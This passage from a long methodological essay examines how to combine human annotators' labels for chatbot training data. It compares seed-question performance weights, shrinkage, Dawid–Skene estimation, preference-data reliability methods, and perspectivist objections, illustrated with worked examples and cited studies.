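| Widely spread | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Mostly middling | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| Mostly good | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Mostly poor | 0.686 | 0.664 | 0.762 | 0.754 |

With fewer than five annotators per item, weighting provided almost no benefit and usually made results slightly worse. For ranked lists, it made results worse with every mix of annotator skill. Many annotation projects, including NVIDIA's preference dataset, have panels of about this size.

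The main cause seems to be poor estimates of skill. When annotators' skill varied widely, the correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.58 with fewer than five annotators per item and 0.89 with five or more. Seeds could reduce this problem because they measure each annotator's reliability without relying on the others. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against seed-based weights than against weights in general. The 90%, 60% and 60% panel shows that weighting can help even with three annotators. Braylan and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that even perfect weights help little when very few people label each item, because those people seldom disagree.

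The benefit of weighting also varies by task. When simulated annotators marked the positions of body parts in images, weighting raised the score from 0.560 to 0.602 even on small panels, provided the annotators' skill varied widely. On two-label tasks, however, the advantage of weighting disappeared at about 14 annotators per item, because the simple majority was usually right by then.

### Shrinking the weights

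Organisers can compromise between full performance weights and equal weights by using shrinkage, which pulls everyone's estimated accuracy towards the group average, and pulls harder when there is less data. Braylan and colleagues recommend it because an overconfident estimate from scarce data can make a weighted vote behave like picking an annotator at random. Their model has a setting for how much annotators can differ, and when it allows the least difference, the model acts almost exactly like an unweighted vote.

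One simple way to do this is to add 20 imaginary seeds to each person's record, with 15 of them correct. An annotator who gets k of n real seeds right then has an estimated accuracy of

(k + 15) / (n + 20)

This suits a workforce whose true accuracies average 75%, with a standard deviation of about nine points. (The earlier correction for short tests pulls estimates towards 50%, and much more weakly.) The lucky annotator with nine out of ten now has a weight of 1.39, while the two with seven have a combined weight of 2.02, so they can again outvote the lucky one, as they should.

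Shrinkage can also underweight a real expert. If a specialist gets nine of ten seeds right and two generalists get six each, the generalists outvote the specialist with a combined weight of 1.69 to 1.39, although true accuracies of 90% and 60% would justify the opposite result. With 20 seeds and the same proportions correct, the specialist narrowly outvotes the generalists.

The amount of shrinkage should therefore depend on how much annotators really differ, which organisers can estimate from the whole workforce's seed scores. They can shrink further if the seeds only partly resemble the target cases.

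### Cost, resentment and dependence on one person

Testing four people on ten seed questions takes 40 answers, enough for the same panel to label ten more target cases. The answer key may take more work to produce than the answers, since a seed question that identifies experts must be hard and still have a firm answer.

However, the same answer key can be used for a whole workforce, and each annotator's scores can accumulate over time. If 5% of items are seeds (questions with known answers), someone who labels chatbot replies for a living will have answered 150 seeds after 3,000 items, which is more than a panel of volcanologists could answer in a one-day meeting.

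Equal weights are also easier to accept. Hanea and colleagues note that nobody has to justify them and that all the experts feel they contribute equally. An annotator whose vote never changes a label may resent that, and has little incentive to read the next reply carefully. Cooke points out that studies always include the reasoning of experts with zero weight. That may satisfy a scientist who cares about the published report, but probably not an annotator whose explanations nobody reads.

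Giving one annotator most of the weight creates a different risk. In the lithium panel, the specialist outweighs the three generalists combined and so decides every label. If the specialist misreads the instructions, the same mistake will recur throughout the dataset.

To check for this kind of dependence, analysts routinely remove seeds and experts one at a time and recalculate the result, as Cooke (2008) describes in *Response to discussants*. In the ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane describe, removing the expert with zero weight did far more damage than removing either of the two weighted experts.

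This defence is weaker for class labels, because a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" has no range of values for zero-weighted experts to help set. A zero-weighted annotator is still a reserve, since the organisers already have another set of answers and seed scores if the specialist leaves. Finding more specialists is better protection. Three who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently would be right 97% of the time by simple majority vote.

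## The case for estimating reliability without seed questions

Organisers could avoid the cost of seed questions if they could work out who is reliable from the labels they are already collecting. Advocates reason that people who know the right answers will tend to agree with one another, while people who guess will agree only by chance.

Agreement rates can reveal an expert even when generalists outnumber the expert. Suppose the specialist is right 90% of the time, each generalist is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the specialist and a generalist agree on 58% of replies (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while two generalists agree on only 52%. The organisers can therefore identify the specialist without an answer key by finding the annotator the others agree with most.

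The gap between 58% and 52% is small, so it takes about 460 shared replies to reach two standard errors. Fifteen seed questions are enough to tell a 90% accurate annotator from a 60% accurate one. But the organisers want labels for those 460 replies anyway, so the extra evidence requires no additional labelling.

The agreement rates would be the same if the specialist were wrong 90% of the time and the generalists 60% of the time. Organisers who have only the labels must therefore assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

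### The Dawid–Skene model

The 1979 method by Dawid and Skene turns this reasoning into a statistical model. It assumes that every case has a true label that nobody observes, that every annotator has a confusion matrix, and that annotators make their mistakes independently given the true label.

If the organisers knew the true labels, they could calculate each confusion matrix, as they do with seeds. If they knew the matrices, they could calculate the probability of each label by adding log-odds weights. They know neither, so they alternate between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

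1. Give each reply a starting probability of being unsafe, usually the share of annotators who marked it "unsafe".
2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key, and estimate everyone's error rates and the base rate from it. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use the error rates and the base rate to recalculate the probability for each reply. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

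Let γᵢ be the current probability that reply i is unsafe. In step 2, the estimated chance that an annotator marks an unsafe reply "unsafe" is

(sum of γᵢ over the replies the annotator marked "unsafe") / (sum of γᵢ over all the replies the annotator labelled)

The rate for safe replies uses 1 − γᵢ in the same way. In step 3, with π as the base rate of unsafe replies, the new probability is

γᵢ = πUᵢ / (πUᵢ + (1 − π)Sᵢ)

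Here Uᵢ is the probability of the panel's votes on reply i if the reply is unsafe, and Sᵢ is the probability of the same votes if it is safe. Each is the product of the probabilities of the annotators' individual votes.

Here is one round for three invented annotators and four replies.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Starting probability of "unsafe" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% | 98% |
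| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | safe | safe | unsafe | 33% | 7% |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 2% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so the base rate is 2 out of 4, or one half. Ana marked replies 1 and 2 "unsafe", and their probabilities add up to 1.67, so her estimated chance of catching an unsafe reply is 1.67/2, or 83%. Ben's is the same. Cleo marked replies 1 and 3 "unsafe", which gives 1.33/2, or 67%. Each person's rate for safe replies happens to equal their rate for unsafe ones.

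On reply 2, Ana's and Ben's votes each multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 5 (83% divided by 17%), and Cleo's "safe" vote halves them. The resulting odds are 12.5 to 1, or a 93% probability.

In the second round, the estimates for Ana and Ben rise to 95% and Cleo's falls to 53%. They eventually settle at 100% for Ana and Ben and 50% for Cleo, whose votes then get zero weight. Four replies are too few to justify that much certainty about anyone, so short records are as risky here as with seed questions.

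### When most annotators share a misconception

The method fails badly if most annotators make the same mistake. This could happen if the lithium panel labels ten replies and none of the three generalists knows that common painkillers can interact with lithium.

| Replies | Truth | Each generalist | Specialist | Starting probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with obvious dangers | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% |
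| 3 harmless ones | safe | safe | safe | 0% |
| 4 about painkillers and lithium | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 25% |

After one round, the probability that the lithium replies are unsafe falls from 25% to 2%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The final estimated error rates are lower for the unreliable annotators than for the reliable ones.

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies each generalist catches | 100% | 43% |
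| Safe replies each generalist passes | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe replies the specialist catches | 100% | 100% |
| Safe replies the specialist passes | 43% | 100% |

The specialist now looks like someone who raises false alarms, so the specialist's "unsafe" votes lose most of their weight.

More labels of the same kind make the problem worse. Under the model, the panel's answers are about 14,000 times as probable with the wrong error rates as with the true ones, because three people would be very unlikely to miss the same four replies independently. With 20 replies in the same proportions, the ratio grows to about 200 million. A model that separates groups of annotators might detect that the specialist differs from the others, but the votes still would not show which group is right.

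McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, observe that shallow information is often widely available, while specialised information that points the other way may reach only a few experts. Organisers most need an expert in such cases.

### Adding a few seeds

The organisers can easily include seeds in expectation-maximisation by fixing each seed's probability at 0 or 1 and estimating everything else as before. However, the target cases can still outweigh the seeds. Suppose the organisers add three lithium seeds to the batch of ten, and the generalists get all three wrong. The probability for the four lithium targets then settles at 46%, so their label is still "safe". Adding a fourth seed raises the probability towards 100%.

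Larger batches need more seeds. With 100 replies in the same proportions, even 30 lithium seeds would leave the probability at 46%. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found a similar problem when they simulated biased workers.

A few seeds are more useful if the organisers estimate the error rates from them alone. Suppose the panel answers six seeds about lithium, three unsafe replies and three safe ones. The generalists get only the safe ones right, and the specialist gets all six. With the earlier correction for short tests, a generalist has an 80% chance of voting "safe" whether the reply is safe or unsafe, so that vote carries no information. The specialist is 80% reliable on both kinds. If the two labels start out equally likely, the specialist's "unsafe" vote on a lithium target now makes it 80% likely to be unsafe.

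This works only if the seeds test the misconception. If all six were about obvious overdoses, everyone would pass and the generalists would still outvote the specialist. Seeds that were all about lithium would make the generalists look useless even on subjects they know well.

### An experiment with 1,200 factual claims

In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found a case where organisers lost no accuracy by doing without known answers. They recruited US citizens online to judge 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, about history, geography, science, politics and social science, sports and leisure, and arts and entertainment. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0 to 100%. The 376 people who finished all six sessions gave 451,200 ratings.

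An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Known answers used | Ratings per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | None | 1 | about 62% |
| Majority vote | None | 10 or more | about 70% |
| Average probability | None | 100 | about 75% |
| Average log-odds | None | 50 or more | about 77% |
| Average log-odds, corrected for each person | 600 | 50 or more | about 82% |
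| Expectation-maximisation | None | 50 or more | about 83% |

Averages outperform the majority vote because they use people's confidence as well as their choice. Log-odds do better still because they give extreme ratings more influence.

The correction in the fifth row adjusts each person's ratings to match their record on 600 claims with known answers:

corrected log-odds = (stated log-odds) / c − b

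Here b measures a person's lean towards "true", and c measures overconfidence. If someone has c = 2 and no lean, the correction turns a stated 90% into 75%. If someone's ratings had little to do with the truth, the correction moves them all close to 50%, so that person has little influence. Accuracy did not improve when Stinson and colleagues used one correction for the whole group, so the gain came from correcting each person separately. This is evidence against equal weights, at least for large crowds.

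The method in the last row extends Dawid–Skene to probabilities. It divides the rating scale into five bins and estimates how often each person uses each bin for true claims and for false ones. It did better than the standard version, which records only whether a rating is above or below 50%. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the correction based on 600 known answers at any of the eight panel sizes tested. This is strong evidence that a crowd's own answers can show who is reliable.

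### Why the probabilities still needed known answers

Expectation-maximisation did poorly at estimating probabilities, which matters to a developer who wants soft labels. Its probabilities were too extreme because, like log-odds weighting, it treats people's judgments as independent. This doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, but a classifier trained on these probabilities would learn to be overconfident.

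Summing everyone's log-odds also gave overconfident results, and averaging them gave underconfident ones. The right answer lies between the two and depends on how much people's knowledge overlaps. Stinson and colleagues found the adjustment by comparing the group's probabilities with at most 100 known answers, using the same formula as for individuals. The adjusted probabilities matched the truth closely on 950 other claims. In principle, a model could estimate the overlap without known answers, but this takes more data than most projects have, since two annotators may have labeled few or none of the same cases.

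Known answers also help when annotators are too new to have a record. With answers to at least 100 claims, Stinson and colleagues could train a model that used only the average, spread and a few other features of the distribution of each claim's ratings. It reached about 83% for people who weren't in its training data, although it needed many ratings per claim.

General-knowledge claims are a favourable test for methods without seed questions. The typical participant was right more often than wrong, so agreement with the crowd was a useful sign of knowledge. On drug interactions, the typical generalist may be wrong more often than right. The experiment also had no specialists for a less informed majority to outvote. Its best results came with at least 50 ratings per claim, whereas annotation panels often have three to five people. Each participant had one set of error rates for all six topics,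 although Stinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reliable on some subjects and not others.

### Reliability estimates for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to comparisons between chatbot replies, in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each annotator prefers reply A, prefers reply B or calls a tie, so the confusion matrix is three by three. After expectation-maximisation, RGPO keeps the most probable answer for each pair and drops the pairs where that answer is a tie.

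RGPO then gives each remaining pair a loss weight. Every annotator has a reliability score, which is the average of their estimated accuracies on the three possible answers. Ignoring votes for a tie, the method calculates what share P of the total reliability lies behind each reply, and from this a consistency score s:

s = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the reliability is evenly split. The loss weight is

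(1 + tanh(s/λ)) / 2

where λ controls how sharply the method favours agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so contested pairs still matter a good deal.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824. They trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods. They measured how often the models' replies beat those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. Compared with an unweighted combination of the votes, RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant.

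Ten of the 15 significant gains came with one training method, SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2. One model won 36.9% of comparisons on the harder benchmark before any of this training, but only 6.1% after ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 and 26.1% with RGPO. With the other two methods, most gains were one to three percentage points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the reliability estimates. These are the win rates, adjusted for reply length, for one model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation.

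| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unweighted votes | 35.6% |
| Loss weights without reliability estimates | 35.8% |
| Reliability estimates without loss weights | 37.5% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% |

The estimates also changed which pairs remained in the training data. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so RGPO discarded far more pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about, the win rate rose only to 36.1%. Removing the pairs with the closest votes would be a more direct comparison.

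The reliability scores also have weaknesses. On MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, and one "annotator" could therefore be several people. The benchmarks also measure general helpfulness, and a model can improve on them without learning anything from outnumbered specialists. A better test would be whether MultiPref's domain experts receive higher reliability scores than its other annotators on questions in the experts' own fields.

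### Classifiers, predictions and other clues

Methods that use only votes struggle when a case has one or two labels. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, add a classifier trained on the whole dataset, which can draw on similar cases. CROWDLAB averages the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' answers. Each annotator's weight depends on how often they agree with others:

w = 1 − (1 − agreement) / (1 − accuracy of always choosing the commonest label)

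Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote. If always choosing "safe" would match the majority 60% of the time, an annotator who matches the majority 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.5, and one who matches it 60% of the time gets a weight of zero.

Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 everyday images, with labels from 511 annotators chosen to be a weak group. Each method ranked the majority labels from least to most trustworthy. With a weaker classifier, errors were about 18 times as common among the 100 labels CROWDLAB ranked lowest as in the whole dataset, and with a stronger one, 21 times. For Dawid–Skene, the figures were 13 and 15. But they trained the classifier on majority votes. On the lithium panel, such a classifier would learn from the generalists that painkillers are safe with lithium, and its agreement with them would look like independent support.

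Peer prediction may identify the right answer even when the majority is wrong. Annotators give their own answer and predict how others will answer. In an example from McCoy and Prelec, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who know this can also guess that most people don't. Suppose 60% say yes, but respondents on average predicted that 75% would. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

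McCoy and Prelec had earlier proved that this approach finds the right answer given enough evidence and an unlimited number of ideally rational respondents. Their 2017 model allows for noise and can estimate expertise across several questions. They report that it performed well on data from seven studies, on subjects including art prices and skin lesions.

The simple rule is risky with four annotators. If the generalists expect almost everyone to say "safe", the specialist's lone vote is enough for "unsafe" to get more votes than predicted and win. A careless annotator who clicked "unsafe" by mistake would usually win too, because one vote is 25% of the panel.

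*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, compares people directly by how well they predict each other's answers. Its example is a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 will rarely predict a 4. So if one person can predict the other's answer but not vice versa, the first is probably better informed. This assumes that both are honest, reason well and start from the same background beliefs. The puzzle also shows that the recorded answer to a seed question can be wrong. It appeared in the 1982 SAT, a US university entrance exam, and the person who set it had the answer wrong.

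Other clues to reliability come from how people answer. Hanea and colleagues tried giving more weight to people who gave narrower ranges, offered more reasons, changed their estimates after discussion or scored well on a background quiz. They compared 21 ways of combining answers, but only one of their three datasets had enough information to test them all. In that dataset, 25 participants judged whether 25 research findings would replicate. Most methods beat a simple average, but not by much. One of the best just moved the group's average further from 50%, without using any information about individuals. Hanea and colleagues say it is unclear whether these clues are worth the effort of collecting them.

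### Does consistency show reliability?

If a question has a right answer, an annotator who contradicts their earlier answer to it must be wrong at least once. Organisers can look for contradictions by repeating a question, rewording it, or checking whether an annotator's answers to related questions are coherent. These checks don't require seed questions or a second annotator, and they don't penalise anyone for holding a minority view.

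Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, automate the check for ratings of offensive comments. A language model sees ten of a person's labels and predicts the rest. If it predicts them poorly, the method treats the person as inconsistent and removes their labels. Dutta and colleagues then had the same model predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. In one dataset, its scores were 0.10 to 0.17 higher after this filter than after one based on agreement with others. In the other dataset, they were about 0.03 higher. This test favours their method, because removing people whom a model finds hard to predict should make the remaining labels easier for that model to predict.

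Inconsistency is common even among ordinary annotators. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which people had rated the same or similar items more than once. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems, but rated a reworded version as completely harmless. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, so organisers couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

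Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from the dataset of harm ratings, which flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did.

A flip shows that the choice of annotators can change the verdict, but not which verdict was right. The more consistent annotators may have read more carefully and noticed more dangers. But someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent too, so the filter may favour people who are strict about everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the labels.

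People who lack the relevant knowledge can still be consistent, as the generalists on the lithium panel were. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who read the question differently can be consistent too. One annotator might consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another consistently takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

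## The case against expertise weights where no answer is correct

Perspectivists argue that many labels express annotators' values or experience, as when someone calls a joke offensive or a reply condescending. Similarly, an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" has not made a factual error. Seed questions about such labels have no correct answer to test annotators against. Organisers can still write an answer key, but it records its author's view, and annotators who share that view get more weight.

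Suppose two careful annotators answer 20 seed questions. Twelve are clear, and both annotators get them right. The other eight are borderline, and the cautious person who wrote the key marked them all "unsafe". The annotator who shares that caution gets 20 out of 20, and the more permissive one gets 12. With log-odds weights and the earlier correction for short tests, their weights are 3.04 and 0.37, so the cautious annotator can outvote eight permissive colleagues. If a permissive person had written the key, the two weights would swap, although neither annotator knows more than the other.

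*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. Annotator i's own view of example j is

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the view the population shares, and δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how this annotator sees the example. In a seed score, that difference counts as error, along with carelessness and ignorance.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found both mistakes and differences of view in DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people judged chatbot replies in 350 conversations. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators had mistakenly marked replies unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting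 a harmful claim, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle either point. Seed scores based on the experts' labels would lower the weight of both groups.

One person can decide much of an answer key. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreement on whether a reply was harmful averaged 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for replies that expressed pity and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed cases, 27% of the 525 total, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe.

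### Coyne's three roles

For Coyne, whether an answer key is appropriate depends on what the annotators are there to do.

Designers may use expertise weights to extend their own judgment to cases they have no time to examine. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project as aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The objection to answer keys does not hold here, because agreement with the designers is the whole purpose.

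Annotators may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a dose is correct or whether most people would find a lyric offensive. Expertise matters for judging the dose. The question about the lyric concerns public opinion, so it is usually answered with a representative sample, though some individuals may be good at judging what others think.

Annotators may instead have authority, so that their judgment counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept. Like voters, members of such a group don't need to show that they are right.

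Coyne discusses answer keys and agreement statistics, not performance weights, but the consequences for weights follow fairly directly.

| Role | Example | Use of seed questions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Designers write the key | By agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | The key comes from independent evidence | By accuracy |
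| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find this lyric offensive? | At most, questions with known survey results | Equal in a representative sample |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take sides in a political controversy? | At most, checks of attention and understanding | Equal votes, or fair shares for groups |

Coyne would not use designers' answer keys in the last two rows. Agreement statistics don't belong there either, because a diverse public has no reason to agree.

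Some combinations of these roles undermine their own purpose. A developer who recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with the staff loses the public's view and copies the staff's inefficiently. The developer may also present the result as the public's decision, which shifts responsibility onto people who had little control over it. Vague instructions also mix the roles. If annotators are told only to make sure that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will apply company policy, others their own standards, and others what they think the community believes. Coyne suggests that this may explain some of the low agreement in preference data.

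Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separable dimensions and giving each its own annotators, instructions and aggregation rule. The problems start when the developer chooses the annotators and writes their instructions, so a better formula for combining votes isn't enough. Even "helpfulness" may need splitting, since it includes both correctness and length. Splitting costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne replies that the same three roles apply to that decision too. That seems right, but the hardest choice then becomes how to weight the dimensions, which is no easier.

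### Three psychiatrists with the same rubric

A study of three psychiatrists by Jafari and colleagues suggests that the objection to expertise weights applies to medicine as well as to jokes and politics. The psychiatrists practised for 90 minutes with a shared rubric of eight scales from 1 to 5. They then rated chatbots' replies without knowing which of four language models had written each one.

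The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for how well a reply stated the chatbot's limits to 0.295 for active listening. With all eight scales pooled, it was 0.269, so roughly 73% of the variation came from differences between raters and measurement error.

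The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. Their ratings differed from the panel's average by a mean of 0.598 points for replies about suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The gap between suicide and attention deficit is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points. Jafari and colleagues stress the disagreement over suicide and self-harm, though it was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

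Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed replies that did no active harm. Psychiatrist B worried about replies so cold that a person would close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C put cultural context first and wanted a chatbot to say explicitly that it was not a professional. On the scale for stating limits, C gave 92% of replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

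Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one of the two would have to abandon a defensible view of good care. As B said in an interview, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they start, and keeping the ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits its callers, though this would still be unequal weighting, based on values instead of test scores.

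Three raters are enough to show that qualified people with a common rubric can disagree in a stable, patterned way, but not how common each outlook is or whether the outlooks caused the ratings. With one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can separate the outlook's effect from that person's experience, temperament or opinion of chatbots. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so there is no measure of how consistent each one was. All three trained in the United States. A low intraclass correlation can also arise partly because the replies were similar in quality, which leaves few real differences to detect.

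Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. On the scale for stating limits, a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, and a 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor doesn't clearly fit anywhere on the scale. A seems to have applied the scale generously and C strictly. It might have helped to ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and whether it should, which depends on values.

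The harm ratings are even harder to interpret. C's were the highest, averaging 4.73 for severity. In the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, which would make C the least worried of the three, but Jafari and colleagues interpret the high ratings as C seeing more danger.

### Removing noise while keeping group differences

If some disagreement is worth keeping, organisers need a way to remove careless answers without removing minority views. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts the Dawid–Skene approach to do this. Dawid–Skene assumes each example has one true label, whereas NUTMEG allows the true label to differ between groups of annotators, such as age groups.

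Each annotator has a competence θ, the probability that they make a proper attempt at a given example. When they do, they give their group's true label. Otherwise they answer by personal habit, such as clicking at random or always choosing "offensive". The model estimates the groups' labels and everyone's competence together, without seed questions.

Suppose two annotators from a minority group each have θ = 0.8 and otherwise choose between two labels at random, so each gives the group's label 90% of the time. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and one of these annotators calls a post offensive, the probability that this is the group's view is 90%. If both do, it is 99%, however many people outside the group disagree. A standard model would tend to rate both annotators as less competent for dissenting.

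Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority, and 500 examples with five labels each. They varied how often the groups differed and how often people answered carelessly. As the groups' views diverged, standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true label per example. An organiser who relied on MACE might therefore mistake a difference between groups for poor work.

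Capturing a small group's views takes many more labels. When the minority was 30% of the annotators, five labels per example were enough for 92% accuracy on its views. At 10%, even 15 labels weren't enough. With five randomly chosen annotators per example, about 59% of examples would have no annotator from a 10% minority, so it makes more sense to recruit from that group than to collect more labels from everyone.

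The simulation favours NUTMEG because it follows the model's assumptions. Annotators in each simulated group agree completely, except when they answer carelessly. Ivey and colleagues also used real data to train classifiers to predict how each demographic group would label text. For politeness, labels from NUTMEG gave better predictions than raw labels or labels from standard methods, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

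Demographic groups may be too crude for some tasks. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation lay between prompts, so traits could never have explained a large share. Still, the figures give reason not to assume that people in the same demographic group share a view.

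NUTMEG also can't distinguish a group's values from its misconceptions. If the organisers made specialists and generalists separate groups, the model could record "unsafe" as the truth about lithium for specialists and "safe" as the truth for generalists. The generalists' gap in knowledge would then enter the training data as a perspective. Before using the model, organisers need to decide which groups are entitled to their own answer, and on which questions.

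### Predicting a population's spread of opinion

When organisers use annotators' labels to estimate public opinion, the correct answer is a distribution, such as 30% "offensive" and 70% "not offensive". They can therefore test a small panel by putting some questions to a large group and checking how well the panel's answers predict the large group's spread of opinion.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, did this with 39 crowd workers in Thailand, who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. Twenty of them supplied the small panels, and the other 19 stood in for the population. The simplest prediction counts panel members equally and pulls the result towards the usual pattern of answers:

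Q(y) = γQ₀(y) + (1 − γ) × (share of the panel answering y or lower)

Q(y) is the predicted share of the population answering y or lower, Q₀(y) is the average share across all questions, and γ sets how much the prediction depends on that average. The alternative was a neural network that learned from other questions how each panel member's answers related to the population's.

On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer people than the simple method to predict equally well. With the answers grouped into five points, it needed 44% fewer. With only two possible answers, it needed about 17 people to match the simple method with 18, so it had almost no advantage. The simple method uses only whether each answer falls above or below a given point. The network can also learn, for example, that one member is always harsh, so a mildly negative answer from that person may mean that most people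 will be positive.

Unequal treatment can therefore make sense even when no opinion is correct, because some people's answers reveal more about what others think. For "safe" or "unsafe" votes, however, this result favours equal weights. Kagrecha and colleagues describe a hypothetical project with 10,000 examples in which the simple method takes 200,000 ratings and the network takes 160,000, including 20,000 from the extra people needed to train it. They did not train a chatbot on the results, and their 19 crowd workers are too few to represent a population well.

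### Contested labels often contain facts

Defenders of performance weights can accept most of this and still reply that few contested labels are purely matters of value. On one scale in their rubric, the psychiatrists estimated how likely a user was to act on harmful content, using bands such as 1–20% and 21–50%. Such a forecast can be right or wrong. Yet agreement was only 0.161 on this scale and 0.204 on clinical correctness, so low agreement doesn't prove that a question has no answer. The correlation between the ratings for likelihood and severity of harm was 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists largely recorded one overall impression twice.

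Careless answers are a problem whether or not a question has a correct answer. Someone who clicks at random contributes no perspective, and someone whose ratings of the same reply vary widely expresses no clear opinion to respect. In DICES, some annotators judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's, and correcting them would have brought their labels closer to their own opinion of the chatbot. So even a panel with authority can be given seed questions that check attention and understanding, provided everyone who passes gets an equal vote.

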